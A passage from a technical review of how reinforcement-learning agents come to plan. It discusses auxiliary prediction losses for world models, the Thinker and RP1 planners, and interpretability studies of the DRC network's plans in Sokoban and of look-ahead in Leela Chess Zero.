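A policy prior saves time in any search by pointing to promising moves. He and colleagues found that it also directs the search to moves the model predicts more accurately. Early in training on Cart Pole, the model's error was smaller along the action sequences explored with the prior than along those explored without it. The prior favours moves the agent often makes, which the model predicts well.

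If an agent starts learning to search by considering small changes to what it already does, it will use its model where the model is most accurate. Model error may then be less of a barrier to learning search than the average error suggests, but the first improvements would also be small.

He and colleagues suggest that reconstruction or self-prediction losses might generalize better than MuZero's when data are scarce, because they give a richer training signal. They didn't test this, but it would fit the gains Anand and colleagues found when they added such losses to MuZero.

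### Teaching a model what is within reach

Several studies from 2026 use LeWorldModel (LeWM), which learns by latent self-prediction from recorded behaviour, without reward. The agent receives a picture of the goal and chooses actions with a fixed search called the cross-entropy method. The search samples a few hundred action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps those that end nearest the goal, samples new sequences similar to these, and repeats. Nearness is the distance between the representations of the predicted end state and the goal.

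Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that this distance is meaningful. Suppose a perfect model represents the agent's state as (0, 0), one goal as (1, 0) and another as (0, 2). The first goal looks nearer. Now multiply the first coordinate of every representation by 10 and adjust the transition model to match. Every prediction is still perfect, but the first goal is now at (10, 0), so the second looks nearer. LeWM also trains its representations to spread out evenly in all directions, which limits this kind of stretching. But this doesn't make distance match the number of steps between two states, so two points on either side of a wall can still look close together.

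Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, tried to correct this with an auxiliary objective called RC-aux. It makes two changes to LeWM's training:

- The model predicts several steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, as it must during planning, and the loss covers every step. This replaces LeWM's one-step loss.
- A new head estimates R(z, z′, h), the probability that the agent can get from z to z′ within h steps. If a recording shows the agent reaching z′ after Δ steps, the correct answer is yes when h is at least Δ and no when it is smaller.

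Without those "no" examples, the head could ignore h and learn only whether two states came from the same recording. Some of the "no" labels may be wrong, since there might be a shorter route that isn't in any recording.

The search can also use the new head. Li and colleagues multiply a plan's distance from the goal by 1 − λR, where R is the highest reachability estimate along the predicted path. This reduces the distance for plans that seem feasible. Setting λ to zero restores the original search, which lets them separate the effect of the training from that of the new scoring rule. As a control, they gave the original LeWM the same amount of extra training.

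| Version | Success on Wall | Success on TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training with the original loss | 52.8% | 84.8% |
| Multi-step prediction only | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Reachability loss only | 60.0% | 92.4% |
| Both losses, original search | 74.8% | 93.2% |
| Both losses, search uses reachability | 83.6% | 98.0% |

In both tasks the agent has to get around a wall. On Wall, the auxiliary losses added 22 of the 30.8 points gained, with no change to the search, and the new scoring rule added the other 8.8. Auxiliary losses can therefore make a model much more useful to a planner.

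The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. On Reacher, where the agent moves a two-jointed arm, success rose from 82.8% to 87.2%. The losses alone didn't help, since success was 81.2% when they were used with the original search. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, success rose from 72.8% to 76.0%, a smaller change than the typical variation between groups of test episodes. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, success fell from 91.2% to 90.8%.

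The form of the loss also mattered. Li and colleagues replaced the reachability head with one that predicted the number of steps between two states, which seems to carry much the same information. Combined with multi-step prediction, this version reached 63.6% on Wall, lower than multi-step prediction alone.

RC-aux also helped without search. When Li and colleagues trained a network to choose actions directly from the representation, RC-aux raised the network's average success on ten robot tasks from 71.2% to 81.2%.

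### When better prediction stops helping

Multi-step prediction helped on Wall, but many researchers still choose between models by their one-step error. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* tests this practice on LeWM. The researchers trained a decoder to read physical positions from the representations of real images, froze it, and applied it to the model's predictions to measure one-step error in physical units. In three separate runs, they then continued training the model for five epochs (passes through the data) and tested planning after each epoch.

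On Push-T, the first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the remaining error by 11%, but success only rose to 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved after the first epoch, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. On another task, TwoRoom, extra training cut the error by 93% while success fell by 0.7 points, well within the noise.

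Success on Push-T leveled off even with room left to improve. From starting positions that were rare in the training data, the original model succeeded 80% of the time. This rose to 89.2% after one epoch and was 87.5% after five. The results are consistent with a planner needing a certain level of accuracy and gaining little beyond it, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Each evaluation used 50 trials and couldn't detect differences below about 4 to 7 points, so small gains remain possible.

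The same study shows how easily the effect of ordinary training can be mistaken for the effect of an auxiliary loss. When the researchers added a loss that trained LeWM's encoder to represent physical positions, the one-step error on TwoRoom fell by 91.8%, but ordinary training for the same number of epochs cut it by 93.1%. Planning success didn't differ reliably between the two in any of the three environments.

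An unmodified model's score on the cube task also varied from 58% to 84% depending on the random seed of the search. RC-aux's gain of 3.2 points on that task is therefore not convincing. Its gain on Wall is too large to dismiss as noise of this kind, and Li and colleagues included the extra-training control.

### Supervising what counts as success

If total prediction error is a poor guide, the errors that matter may be those in the quantities that determine success. In one cube-stacking task, a trial succeeds if the stacked cube ends within 4 cm of its goal position and the robot's hand within 2 cm. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) found that a linear readout of LeWM's representation typically misplaced the hand by about 3.2 cm. That error is larger than the 2 cm tolerance, so a search that relies on such a representation has trouble distinguishing success from a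 near miss.

The designers added a loss that trains the encoder's output and the model's predictions to contain the quantities in the success criterion. A linear head predicts these quantities during training, and the designers discard it afterwards, so the search stays the same. They trained the models with and without the loss on the same data for the same number of epochs, and tested them on the same 2,000 trials.

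The effect on the stacking task depended on which quantities the loss covered. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points. In some trials the cube started at its target position, so only the hand had to move.

| Loss covers | All trials | Only the hand must move | A cube must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand only | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cubes only | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

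Covering only the hand or only the cubes appeared to have almost no overall effect, because a gain in one kind of trial cancelled a loss in the other. Covering both raised success from 30.1% to about 35%. Success rose by 3.5 points on Push-T with both quantities covered, and by 3.4 points on the cube task, whose criterion includes only the cube's position. Covering quantities outside the criterion, such as the hand in the cube task, made no significant difference.

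Covering the whole criterion didn't always help. In a task where the robot inserts a pod into a coffee machine, covering only the pod raised success by 3.9 points, while covering both the pod and the hand lowered it by 0.6 points, which wasn't significant.

A more accurate representation sometimes came with worse planning. Hara and Suzuki tried the loss on a system that used a frozen V-JEPA 2, a large pretrained video encoder. The error in the predicted hand position fell from 1.18 cm to 0.58 cm, but success on the stacking task fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Neither of the two other distance measures they tried in the search restored the original success rate.

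They also mixed a demonstrated action sequence with 63 noisy copies to test whether LeWM ranked good plans highly. The original model put the demonstration in its top five in 50% of trials. The model trained with the hand-only loss did so in 85%, but its overall success rate was slightly lower than the original model's. A planner also considers action sequences that are very different from a good plan, so it can still choose a bad one even if the model ranks slight variations on the good plan well.

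Each condition in the main comparison had only one training run, so these results are less certain than they might seem from 2,000 trials. When Hara and Suzuki trained five stacking models with both quantities covered, using different seeds and loss weights, the gains ranged from 1.35 to 11.35 points.

Hara and Suzuki's gain on Push-T also contrasts with the null result for physical positions in the one-step study. They trained their models from scratch and applied the loss to both predictions and encodings, whereas the other researchers fine-tuned a trained model and applied the loss only to encodings. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

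These studies imply that, for the hypothesis, an auxiliary loss supplies a good transition model only if that model makes planning more rewarding. In the toy model, a more accurate transition model always made planning more worthwhile. In practice, an auxiliary loss can lower prediction error for a long time without making planning more rewarding, so reward does not further reinforce the agent's reliance on its model.

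### How Thinker learns to search

Thinker, the agent by Chung and colleagues, has to learn for itself how to search with its model. Each move in the real environment works as follows:

1. The model encodes the current state, which becomes the root of a search tree.
2. The agent chooses an imaginary action. The model predicts the next state and its reward, estimates the value of that state, and suggests what to do there.
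3. The agent also decides whether to continue from the predicted state or return to the root. After five steps in a row, the wrapper forces it to return.
4. The wrapper updates a summary of the tree. For each action, this includes the average and best predicted returns so far and how often the agent has tried it.
5. After 19 imaginary actions, the agent chooses a real one.

The agent starts with no rule for choosing imaginary actions or for turning their results into a real move. An ordinary model-free algorithm trains it to do both, using only the rewards from real moves. The agent therefore gains nothing from finding a plan that the model overrates, unless the plan also works in reality.

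Separate losses train the model on stored experience. One network learns to predict states, rewards and the end of the episode, and another learns to predict values and the agent's actions. The state loss compares the features that the value-and-action network extracts from predicted and real images, rather than the images' pixels. In Breakout, a model trained to match pixels produced sharp images with the ball missing, since the ball covers only a few pixels. With the feature loss, models usually learned to predict the ball early in training. As in Hara and Suzuki's experiments, it helped to give the model information about which details mattered.

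Chung and colleagues compared Thinker with other agents on Sokoban:

| Agent | Solved after 20 million frames | Solved after 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, original results | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, as reproduced by Chung and colleagues | 68% | 92% |
| IMPALA with a ResNet (model-free) | 14% | 45% |
| I2A (fixed pattern of imagined rollouts) | 21% | 43% |
| DreamerV3 | 12% | 32% |
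| MuZero | 0% | 21% |

These figures show how fast each agent learned, not how good it could become. Hamrick and colleagues' full MuZero, for example, eventually solved 97% of levels. Thinker also used far more computation per frame than the model-free agents. A Thinker run took about seven days, compared with two for DRC and one for the same learning algorithm without the wrapper.

DRC, the recurrent architecture from *An investigation of model-free planning*, has no supplied model. It learned more slowly than Thinker at first but had almost caught up after 50 million frames. So a network doesn't need a supplied model to perform well on Sokoban, at least if its structure suits the game as well as DRC's does.

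### What the agent learned and which parts it needed

Thinker's planning differed from both exhaustive search and Monte Carlo tree search. It chose real actions using the predicted returns and how often it had tried each action. It also learned to go back to the root when an imagined sequence of actions reached a state it couldn't undo, whereas tree search goes back at the first unvisited position.

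Chung and colleagues confirmed that the agent relied on this planning by varying the number of imaginary actions after training. Planning improved performance significantly, even at the end of training. The network that suggests actions to the agent also did worse when it played alone, without search.

A separate experiment trained agents with different numbers of imaginary actions per real move. Nine worked as well as 19. Even one imaginary action was enough to outperform the same algorithm without the wrapper, so a very shallow search can help a learned planner too.

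The most informative ablations removed parts of the wrapper:

- An agent with memory learned well without the summary of past returns and visit counts, and an agent with the summary learned well without memory.
- An agent with neither failed to learn to plan, because it couldn't recall what its earlier imaginary actions had led to.
- An agent with memory still failed to learn if it lacked the summary and also the model's value estimates and suggested actions.

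An agent could learn from reward to record and compare the results of imaginary actions, which is much of the comparison loop, but only when it already had a transition model, a scorer and a source of sensible candidates. This is the best evidence so far that giving an agent some parts of a planner can enable it to learn the rest. It also suggests that a loss for predicting the next state would not be enough by itself for an agent to learn to plan.

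Chung and colleagues also removed the state-prediction loss, so the model predicted only rewards, values and actions, much as MuZero's does. They found that the state-prediction loss was critical to performance. This ablation differs from those on MuZero and MR.Q in that the agent had to learn how to search.

The result still has two possible explanations. An agent trained without the loss may never have learned to search, or it may have learned to search equally well but with a worse model. Researchers could distinguish these by giving the trained agent a better model and checking whether its play improves immediately.

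On Atari, the wrapper raised the median score across 57 games from 102% to 261% of human performance. It helped most in games with fast-moving objects and less in games like Qbert, where the agent makes a real decision only once every five or more actions, so a five-step search covers just one decision.

### Learning to improve a whole plan

Sommer and Schilling left a different part of the search to learning. Their agent, RP1, starts with a plan of 25 actions, all set to zero, and repeatedly improves it. At each round, a frozen world model predicts where the plan leads. A separate value function, trained on recorded behaviour, then estimates how many steps would remain to the goal. A neural network f receives the plan a_k, this estimate v_k, and the gradient g_k, which shows how small changes to each action would alter the estimate. It outputs a change to the plan:

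a_{k+1} = clip( a_k + f(a_k, v_k, g_k) )

The clipping keeps actions within the range found in the training data. Training adjusts f to minimize the predicted number of steps remaining under the final plan. The network doesn't receive the current state or the goal directly, so it has to learn a general way of improving plans rather than which action suits which situation.

On the cube task with LeWM, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for the cross-entropy method using the same value function. An agent that did nothing would have succeeded in 56.0%. RP1 called the model 9 times per decision, and the cross-entropy method called it 9,000 times.

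The quality of the scorer sometimes mattered more than the search. When the goal in TwoRoom was 25 steps away, replacing distance with the learned value function raised the cross-entropy method from 84.0% to 100%, the same as RP1. But on Reacher, the same replacement lowered it from 98.7% to 88.0%.

RP1 learns from predicted outcomes instead of real ones, so it can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Sommer and Schilling found that LeWM sometimes predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm after the gripper had missed it. They ran the trained planner to collect new experience, including failures, improved the world model with that experience, and retrained the planner. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, another world model. Thinker avoids much of this problem because its reward always comes from the real environment.

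### Did the agents use their models more as accuracy improved?

If auxiliary losses make planning learnable, an agent should begin to rely on its model once the model becomes accurate enough. Neither Thinker nor RP1 tests this clearly. Thinker always takes 19 imaginary actions, however poor the model is. It can learn to ignore the results, but Chung and colleagues didn't report how much it relied on them at different stages of training. They noticed that its Atari scores were usually still rising faster than those of other agents at the end of training, and they suggest that using a model is an extra skill that takes longer to learn. But the model and the value estimates were improving at the same time, so the curves don't show which caused the rise.

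RP1's world model finishes training before the planner starts to learn, so the two can't develop together. The retraining experiment shows that a better model makes the planner more successful, but the planner already depended on the model for every decision.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar describe a more suitable design in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024). Their recurrent agent chooses when to imagine a rollout, so a researcher could compare how often it does so with the accuracy of its predictions. For an agent like Thinker, a researcher could instead replace the imagined results with ones from an unrelated state at several points in training and measure how far the score falls.

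### What the interface adds

Besides training a model, both agents' designers built an interface that passes proposed actions to the model and returns the results to the part of the agent that makes decisions. An auxiliary loss doesn't create such an interface.

| Part of the planner | Thinker | RP1 | Network with only a next-state loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | Trained by a separate loss | Trained in advance, then frozen | Trained by the loss |
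| Scoring | Value estimates from the model | Separate value function | Must come from elsewhere |
| Candidate actions | Learned, with suggestions from the model | Learned changes to a plan | Must be learned |
| Sending candidates to the model | Built in | Built in | Must be learned |
| Using the results | Learned, with a built-in summary | Learned, for a fixed number of rounds | Must be learned |

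In the toy model's terms, the interface starts the comparison loop with a quality s above zero. The auxiliary loss failed when s started at zero. Thinker's success is compatible with that failure and doesn't show that a loss could work without the interface.

One version of Thinker comes close to testing this. Chung and colleagues trained an agent that received the model's internal representation and value estimates but could not take imaginary actions. It resembled an ordinary agent with auxiliary losses, and it did worse than the same algorithm without the wrapper. They suspected that it relied too much on the value estimates and neglected the rest of its input. When they randomly hid the tree information 20% of the time, the agent improved, but only to the level of the unwrapped algorithm.

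The prediction losses therefore gave no visible advantage on Sokoban until the agent could query the model. An important limitation of the test is that the reward gradient never reached the model's weights, so reward couldn't reshape the transition model into part of a search, which could happen in a single network trained on both prediction and reward.

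## Planning that forms from reward alone

DRC, the recurrent network that nearly matched Thinker on Sokoban, had no separately trained model or interface for consulting one, but several studies of its internals conclude that it learned to plan. If they are right, auxiliary losses are not always necessary for learning to plan. How widely this result generalizes depends on how gradually the planner formed and on what the designers supplied in place of a prediction loss.

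### What DRC had to work with

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory keeps the layout of an image. Each square of the puzzle has its own 32 numbers in each layer, and the layer updates them from the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Most research concerns the version with three such layers, which runs the whole stack three times before every move. Researchers call each run a tick. If s is the memory, i the encoded image and f one run of the stack, then

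s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can go on working on a plan while it acts.

The training loss in *An investigation of model-free planning* has terms for the policy and the value function, a small bonus for varied actions, and penalties on large outputs and weights. The value function is the only prediction it trains. After a billion steps of training, DRC solved more unseen levels than any of the networks in the comparison:

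| Network | Distinguishing feature | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | Memory laid out like the board | 99% |
| ResNet | Very deep, no memory | 96% |
| CNN | Ordinary image network, no memory | 92% |
| I2A | Imagines futures with a trained model | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | Memory with no spatial layout | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Layers arranged as a planning algorithm | 56% |

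I2A was the only agent with a loss for predicting the next frame and reward, and it did worse than a plain image network. ATreeC's poor score is harder to interpret. Its network was structured like a tree search, but it trained without the auxiliary losses that can tie the tree's nodes to real states and rewards. The score might mean that a planner's structure is little use without such losses, or just that this structure suits Sokoban badly.

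### Why extra thinking time suggested planning

*An investigation of model-free planning* tested the effect of extra thinking time by holding the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same image. DRC then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, but the flat LSTM didn't improve.

A less interesting explanation is that each layer passes information only to neighbouring squares, so even a network with a fixed set of reflexes might need several ticks to carry information from one side of the board to the other.

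Bush and colleagues ran a more specific test on hand-built levels. In each, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra thinking time. To solve at least half, it needed two extra thinking steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. A search working backwards from the far end should produce this pattern, but so should information that moves slowly through the network.

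The trained agent also delays acting to gain time for computation. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. It mostly did this in the first five steps of a level. Giving it six steps of computation before its first move removed about 75% of these early circles. When they retrained the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still more and walked in circles less. Training on reward had evidently taught the network to accept a small loss of reward in exchange for more time to compute.

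### Reading the plan

To find out how the network used the time, Bush and colleagues trained probes on its memory. They guessed that a planner on a grid would track two things for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

A probe given only the 32 numbers at one square was usually right. For box pushes, its F1 score in the middle layer was between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) A probe given the raw image instead scored only 0.40 to 0.42, even when its input included the eight surrounding squares. The information therefore came from the network's own computation.

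The plan takes the form of a map, on which arrows usually join into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some levels, the network first routes two boxes to the same target and then reassigns one of them. Bush and colleagues also looked for a list of upcoming actions, such as "left in three steps' time", but found little sign of one.

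The researchers then held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and read the map after every tick. Over 1,000 levels, the map predicted the agent's later behavior steadily better as the ticks passed. In the corridor levels, the route grew backward from the far end of the corridor until it reached the entrance, and the agent then stopped planning to push the first box onto its target. This fits a search much better than a reflex delayed until information arrives.

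The network formed routes between boxes and targets even in levels where Bush and colleagues had removed the agent from the board. No action was possible in those levels, and training had never included one like them, so the network can't have been reproducing its usual behavior.

### Redirecting the agent

To check that the agent uses this plan, Bush and colleagues edited it on 400 levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. The routes were for the agent in half the levels and for a box in the other half. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

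| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between random probes. A crude disturbance is sometimes enough to steer the agent away from the short route. The gap is still large in every row except the first box result.

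Much of the effect on the agent's own route came from the "never" patterns, which work like a wall across the short path. Without them, the interventions succeeded less often, particularly for the agent's route. But the researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the network filled in the rest.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues built 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking time. When they edited its memory to represent a plan to step into the corridor, it could solve levels that it otherwise failed. Inserting this part of the plan had the same effect as the computation that would normally have produced it.

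### How the weights build a plan

Probes don't show how the network produces its map. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) manually examined all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number for every square. They classed 59 as path channels, which store where the agent and the boxes will go. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others the moves after that, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square at different times.

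To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels remembered from the previous step but let the channels recompute what they could from the current image. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Group size doesn't explain the difference, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends on a plan it carries from one step to the next.

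The weights that extend the plan are 3×3 grids called kernels. If the activation of a path channel at one square indicates that a box will move right, a kernel activates the same channel one square to the right, where the box will be. Weaker kernels let a path turn a corner. These kernels are the partial transition model. Negative activations at walls stop the kernels from extending a path into squares that no box could enter.

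Those negative activations also let the network abandon a bad route. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched a path grow backwards from the target, pass a fork and run into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the path to the fork and weakened the chosen direction, so the other direction took over and reached the box. When they made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this on 512 levels, at moments when a planned path was fading next to a negative square. Reversing the sign preserved the path in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

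It is less clear whether this amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network did not search, because they couldn't find any representation of how good each plan was. The later analysis identified the strength of a path's activation as a candidate, but that strength is a poor measure of reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. The network normally prefers short routes because they tend to connect sooner, and it doesn't seem to compare their lengths.

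The agent forms candidate routes, rules out impossible ones and chooses one of the rest, so it plans. But it compares routes more crudely than Monte Carlo tree search does, which is probably easier to learn.

### When the parts appeared

DRC already solved 80% of levels after 20 million steps, and later studies that saved copies of the network during training found most signs of planning at around the same time. This suggests that the planner's parts were of some use on their own, because otherwise training should have struggled to start.

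| Steps of training | What researchers observed |
|---|---|
| 0–10 million | The weights by which competing directions suppress each other are close to zero |
| 10–19 million | These weights take on the pattern seen in the finished network |
| Within 50 million | Probes can read most of the plan, plans improve with extra ticks, and thinking time helps the agent solve more levels |
| Within 70 million | Most of the benefit of thinking time has appeared |
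| 70–200 million | The benefit grows a little further on hard levels |

The first two rows come from the dissection by Taufeeque and colleagues, the third from Bush and colleagues, and the last two from the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues. The networks share an architecture but come from different training runs, one lasting 250 million steps and the others 2 billion, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

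The second row looks like a sudden jump, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it a rapid phase transition. Some of the suddenness comes from how they measured it. They took the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves (self) and to the channels for other directions (cross), and computed

W = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

W is +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small they are. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same score as the finished network's weights of about 0.5 and −0.2. The jump from −1 to +1 therefore shows when the signs became correct. The weights kept growing long afterwards, as one would expect if the mechanism began weak and slightly useful.

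This measurement also covers only the mechanism that chooses between paths. Taufeeque and colleagues write that this mechanism and the kernels that extend paths emerge in distinct phases, but they don't report when the kernels emerge. That timing matters most for the auxiliary-loss hypothesis, because the kernels are the closest thing in the network to a transition model.

### What a correlation across checkpoints can establish

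Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million. For each one, they measured how accurately newly trained probes could decode the plan, and how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with five thinking steps but not without them. These two measures were strongly correlated. The thinking steps began to help reliably only once the probes could decode the plan fairly well. They also began to help at about the point in training when the agent's plans started to improve during those steps.

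This correlation is some evidence that the readable plan is connected to the benefit of thinking, but it doesn't prove it. Almost everything about a network improves early in training, and any two things that improve together will be correlated. The 50 checkpoints also come from a single run, so they aren't 50 independent tests. The interventions on the finished network are much better evidence that the agent uses its plan.

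Probe scores can also rise during training just because the agent's behaviour becomes more regular. The probes predict what the agent will do, and an untrained agent behaves erratically, so its future moves are hard to predict whether or not it has a plan. Bush and colleagues retrained the probes for each checkpoint, which keeps the labels correct but doesn't remove this effect. Comparing each checkpoint with a probe that sees only the image would help to separate this effect from the development of planning.

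Thinking time is also an imperfect measure of planning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of extra thinking time on medium levels slowly declined late in training, even though the agent kept planning. They suspect that the agent had learned when to pause on its own, so forced pauses added less. The measure can also fail early in training, when an agent may be too weak to solve a medium level however long it thinks.

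Even a perfect correlation would not show the order in which the parts of the planner formed. The probes detect a plan, which depends on both a transition model and some process that uses it. No one has measured when each part formed, so the checkpoints are compatible with at least two possibilities. The kernels might have become accurate first and gone unused until the rest of the planner developed. Or each small improvement in the kernels might have immediately extended the plan by another square and earned a little more reward.

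The second history seems more likely. The agent had no loss for predicting the next state, so nothing would have trained a transition model it wasn't using. A plan one or two squares long is also useful by itself, because the agent can use it to choose which way to push a box that is nearly at its target. This would resemble the version of the toy model in which a better model also helps the reactive policy and the barrier disappears.

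To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers could measure the strength of the extension kernels at each checkpoint, then disable them and count how many fewer levels the agent solves. If the kernels began to form before they were useful, disabling them would make no difference at first, whereas if they helped throughout, the drop in levels solved would grow in step with their strength.

### The value function as a hidden auxiliary loss

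DRC did learn a value function, and in Sokoban this may have been an unusually good substitute for an auxiliary loss. The agent receives a fixed penalty for every step, so an accurate value estimate depends on how many steps remain, which the network can compute most easily from a complete plan. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably estimates value by counting the active squares in its path channels.

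Because the value head shares its layers with the policy, the value loss could have trained the network to represent the later part of a route before that was useful to the policy. Under the hypothesis, an auxiliary loss can have this effect. None of these DRC studies blocked the value loss from updating the shared layers, so the contribution of value prediction is unknown.

The evidence shows that a network can learn to plan without a loss for predicting observations, states or immediate rewards, but not that it can learn to plan from reward without any prediction at all.

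### How much the architecture and the puzzle supplied

DRC's layout fits Sokoban closely. A push moves a box by one square, and a 3×3 kernel reaches one square in each direction. Because the same kernel applies everywhere, the network has to learn the effect of a push to the right only once. The memory has a place for every square, which makes it easy to store a map of arrows, and the ticks repeat the same computation regardless of what the network has learned. The architecture thus provides much of the comparison loop's structure before training begins, somewhat as Thinker's interface did.

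The flat LSTM had the same three layers and three ticks as DRC but no spatial layout, and it solved 74% of levels compared with DRC's 99%. Without the spatial layout, recurrence and reward were not enough to match DRC, at least within a billion steps.

Less specialized networks still show some signs of planning. Bush and colleagues examined a version with nine layers and one tick per move, which is closer to an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and thinking time let it solve another 5.3% of medium ones. A version with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% and gained only 0.8%. They also found a readable plan in a ResNet with no memory, where the plan seemed to develop from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. Interventions could redirect that network too. But all three networks keep the layout of the board, so the results are stronger evidence against the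 objection about ticks than against the one about space.

The puzzle's rules are also local, meaning that what happens to a square depends on its neighbours. Bush and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on a different game, Mini PacMan, in which ghosts chase the agent around a maze, and found little. A probe for squares that the agent would leave in the next 16 steps worked better, and the routes it showed seemed to lead towards pills or edible ghosts, but Bush and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary. *An investigation of model-free planning* reports that DRC also learned Boxworld almost perfectly. Boxworld's rules aren't local, since a key can open a box on the far side of the room, but the result concerns only scores.

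Sokoban's levels and rewards probably made the first steps toward planning easier as well. The agent earns a point for every box it places, so a plan for one box earns reward even if the agent never finishes the level. The training set of 900,000 levels also includes many easy ones. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of their own training levels than networks trained on the full set. The paper suggests that a large set works as a natural curriculum, with easy levels preparing the agent for harder ones. An environment that rewarded only complete solutions to hard levels would be a much harder test of the coordination barrier.

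Training a DRC network on this task reliably produces a planner, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found similar path channels and extension kernels in all of them. Most also had the mechanism by which one direction suppresses the others.

These studies can't show whether an auxiliary loss would have helped. A network trained to predict the next board might have formed the same kernels sooner, or formed them where the flat LSTM did not. *An investigation of model-free planning* mentions that UNREAL's losses could easily be combined with DRC, but its experiments don't test the combination.

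### A chess network trained to imitate search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) also reports look-ahead, in the network inside the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, but this network did not learn from reward alone. Leela normally combines the network with a tree search. Jenner and colleagues examined the network by itself, as it chose a move in a single pass.

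In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Changing the activations on the square where that later move would land also had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. The network was therefore using information about a future move to choose its current one.

Leela's network learns to reproduce the conclusions of a tree search, as MuZero's policy network does, and to predict the result of the game. The finding shows that a network trained to imitate a search can learn to do some looking ahead internally, which helps answer a question that MuZero's scores left open. It provides little evidence about whether reward alone would have been enough to produce this ability. Bush and colleagues also note that the chess study tested for look-ahead and not for a wider ability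 to plan.

### A foraging agent with a position loss

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied an agent in a much less orderly setting than Sokoban. The agent has to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96×96 world, and it sees only the area around it. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. Whenever the agent dies, it starts again in a new world. It uses an ordinary recurrent network whose memory has no map-like layout.

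The agent first explores in loops around its starting point and later travels mostly between patches it has already found. A decoder could use the agent's memory to predict its position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard this as a strong sign of planning, and stress that they gave the agent no training objective for planning or modelling the future.

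Simmons-Edler and colleagues did, however, add an auxiliary loss that trained an extra output to report the agent's current position relative to where it started. This loss concerns the present, but the agent can't see its coordinates, so it has to work them out by adding up its own movements. This requires learning how each action changes its position, which is a small part of a transition model. They report that the loss strongly affected the network's internal representation, produced complex, animal-like behaviour, and improved performance in the largest worlds.

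The foraging agent is therefore not evidence that planning can form without auxiliary losses, and it may be a mild example of such losses helping. The evidence of planning is also weaker than in Sokoban, because an agent walking towards a patch it has picked has a predictable future even if it never compared patches or worked out a route. To tell whether the agent was planning, researchers would have to edit the predicted destination and see whether the agent changed course, then repeat the test on agents trained without the position loss.

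## Path-finding tasks where the barrier is known

In Sokoban, a plan one or two squares long probably earns some reward, so DRC may never have faced much of a coordination barrier. To test whether an extra prediction target can remove such a barrier, researchers need a task in which a partial solution brings no benefit. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task that comes close in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, although they were studying language models and used no rewards.

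### One hard step and many easy ones

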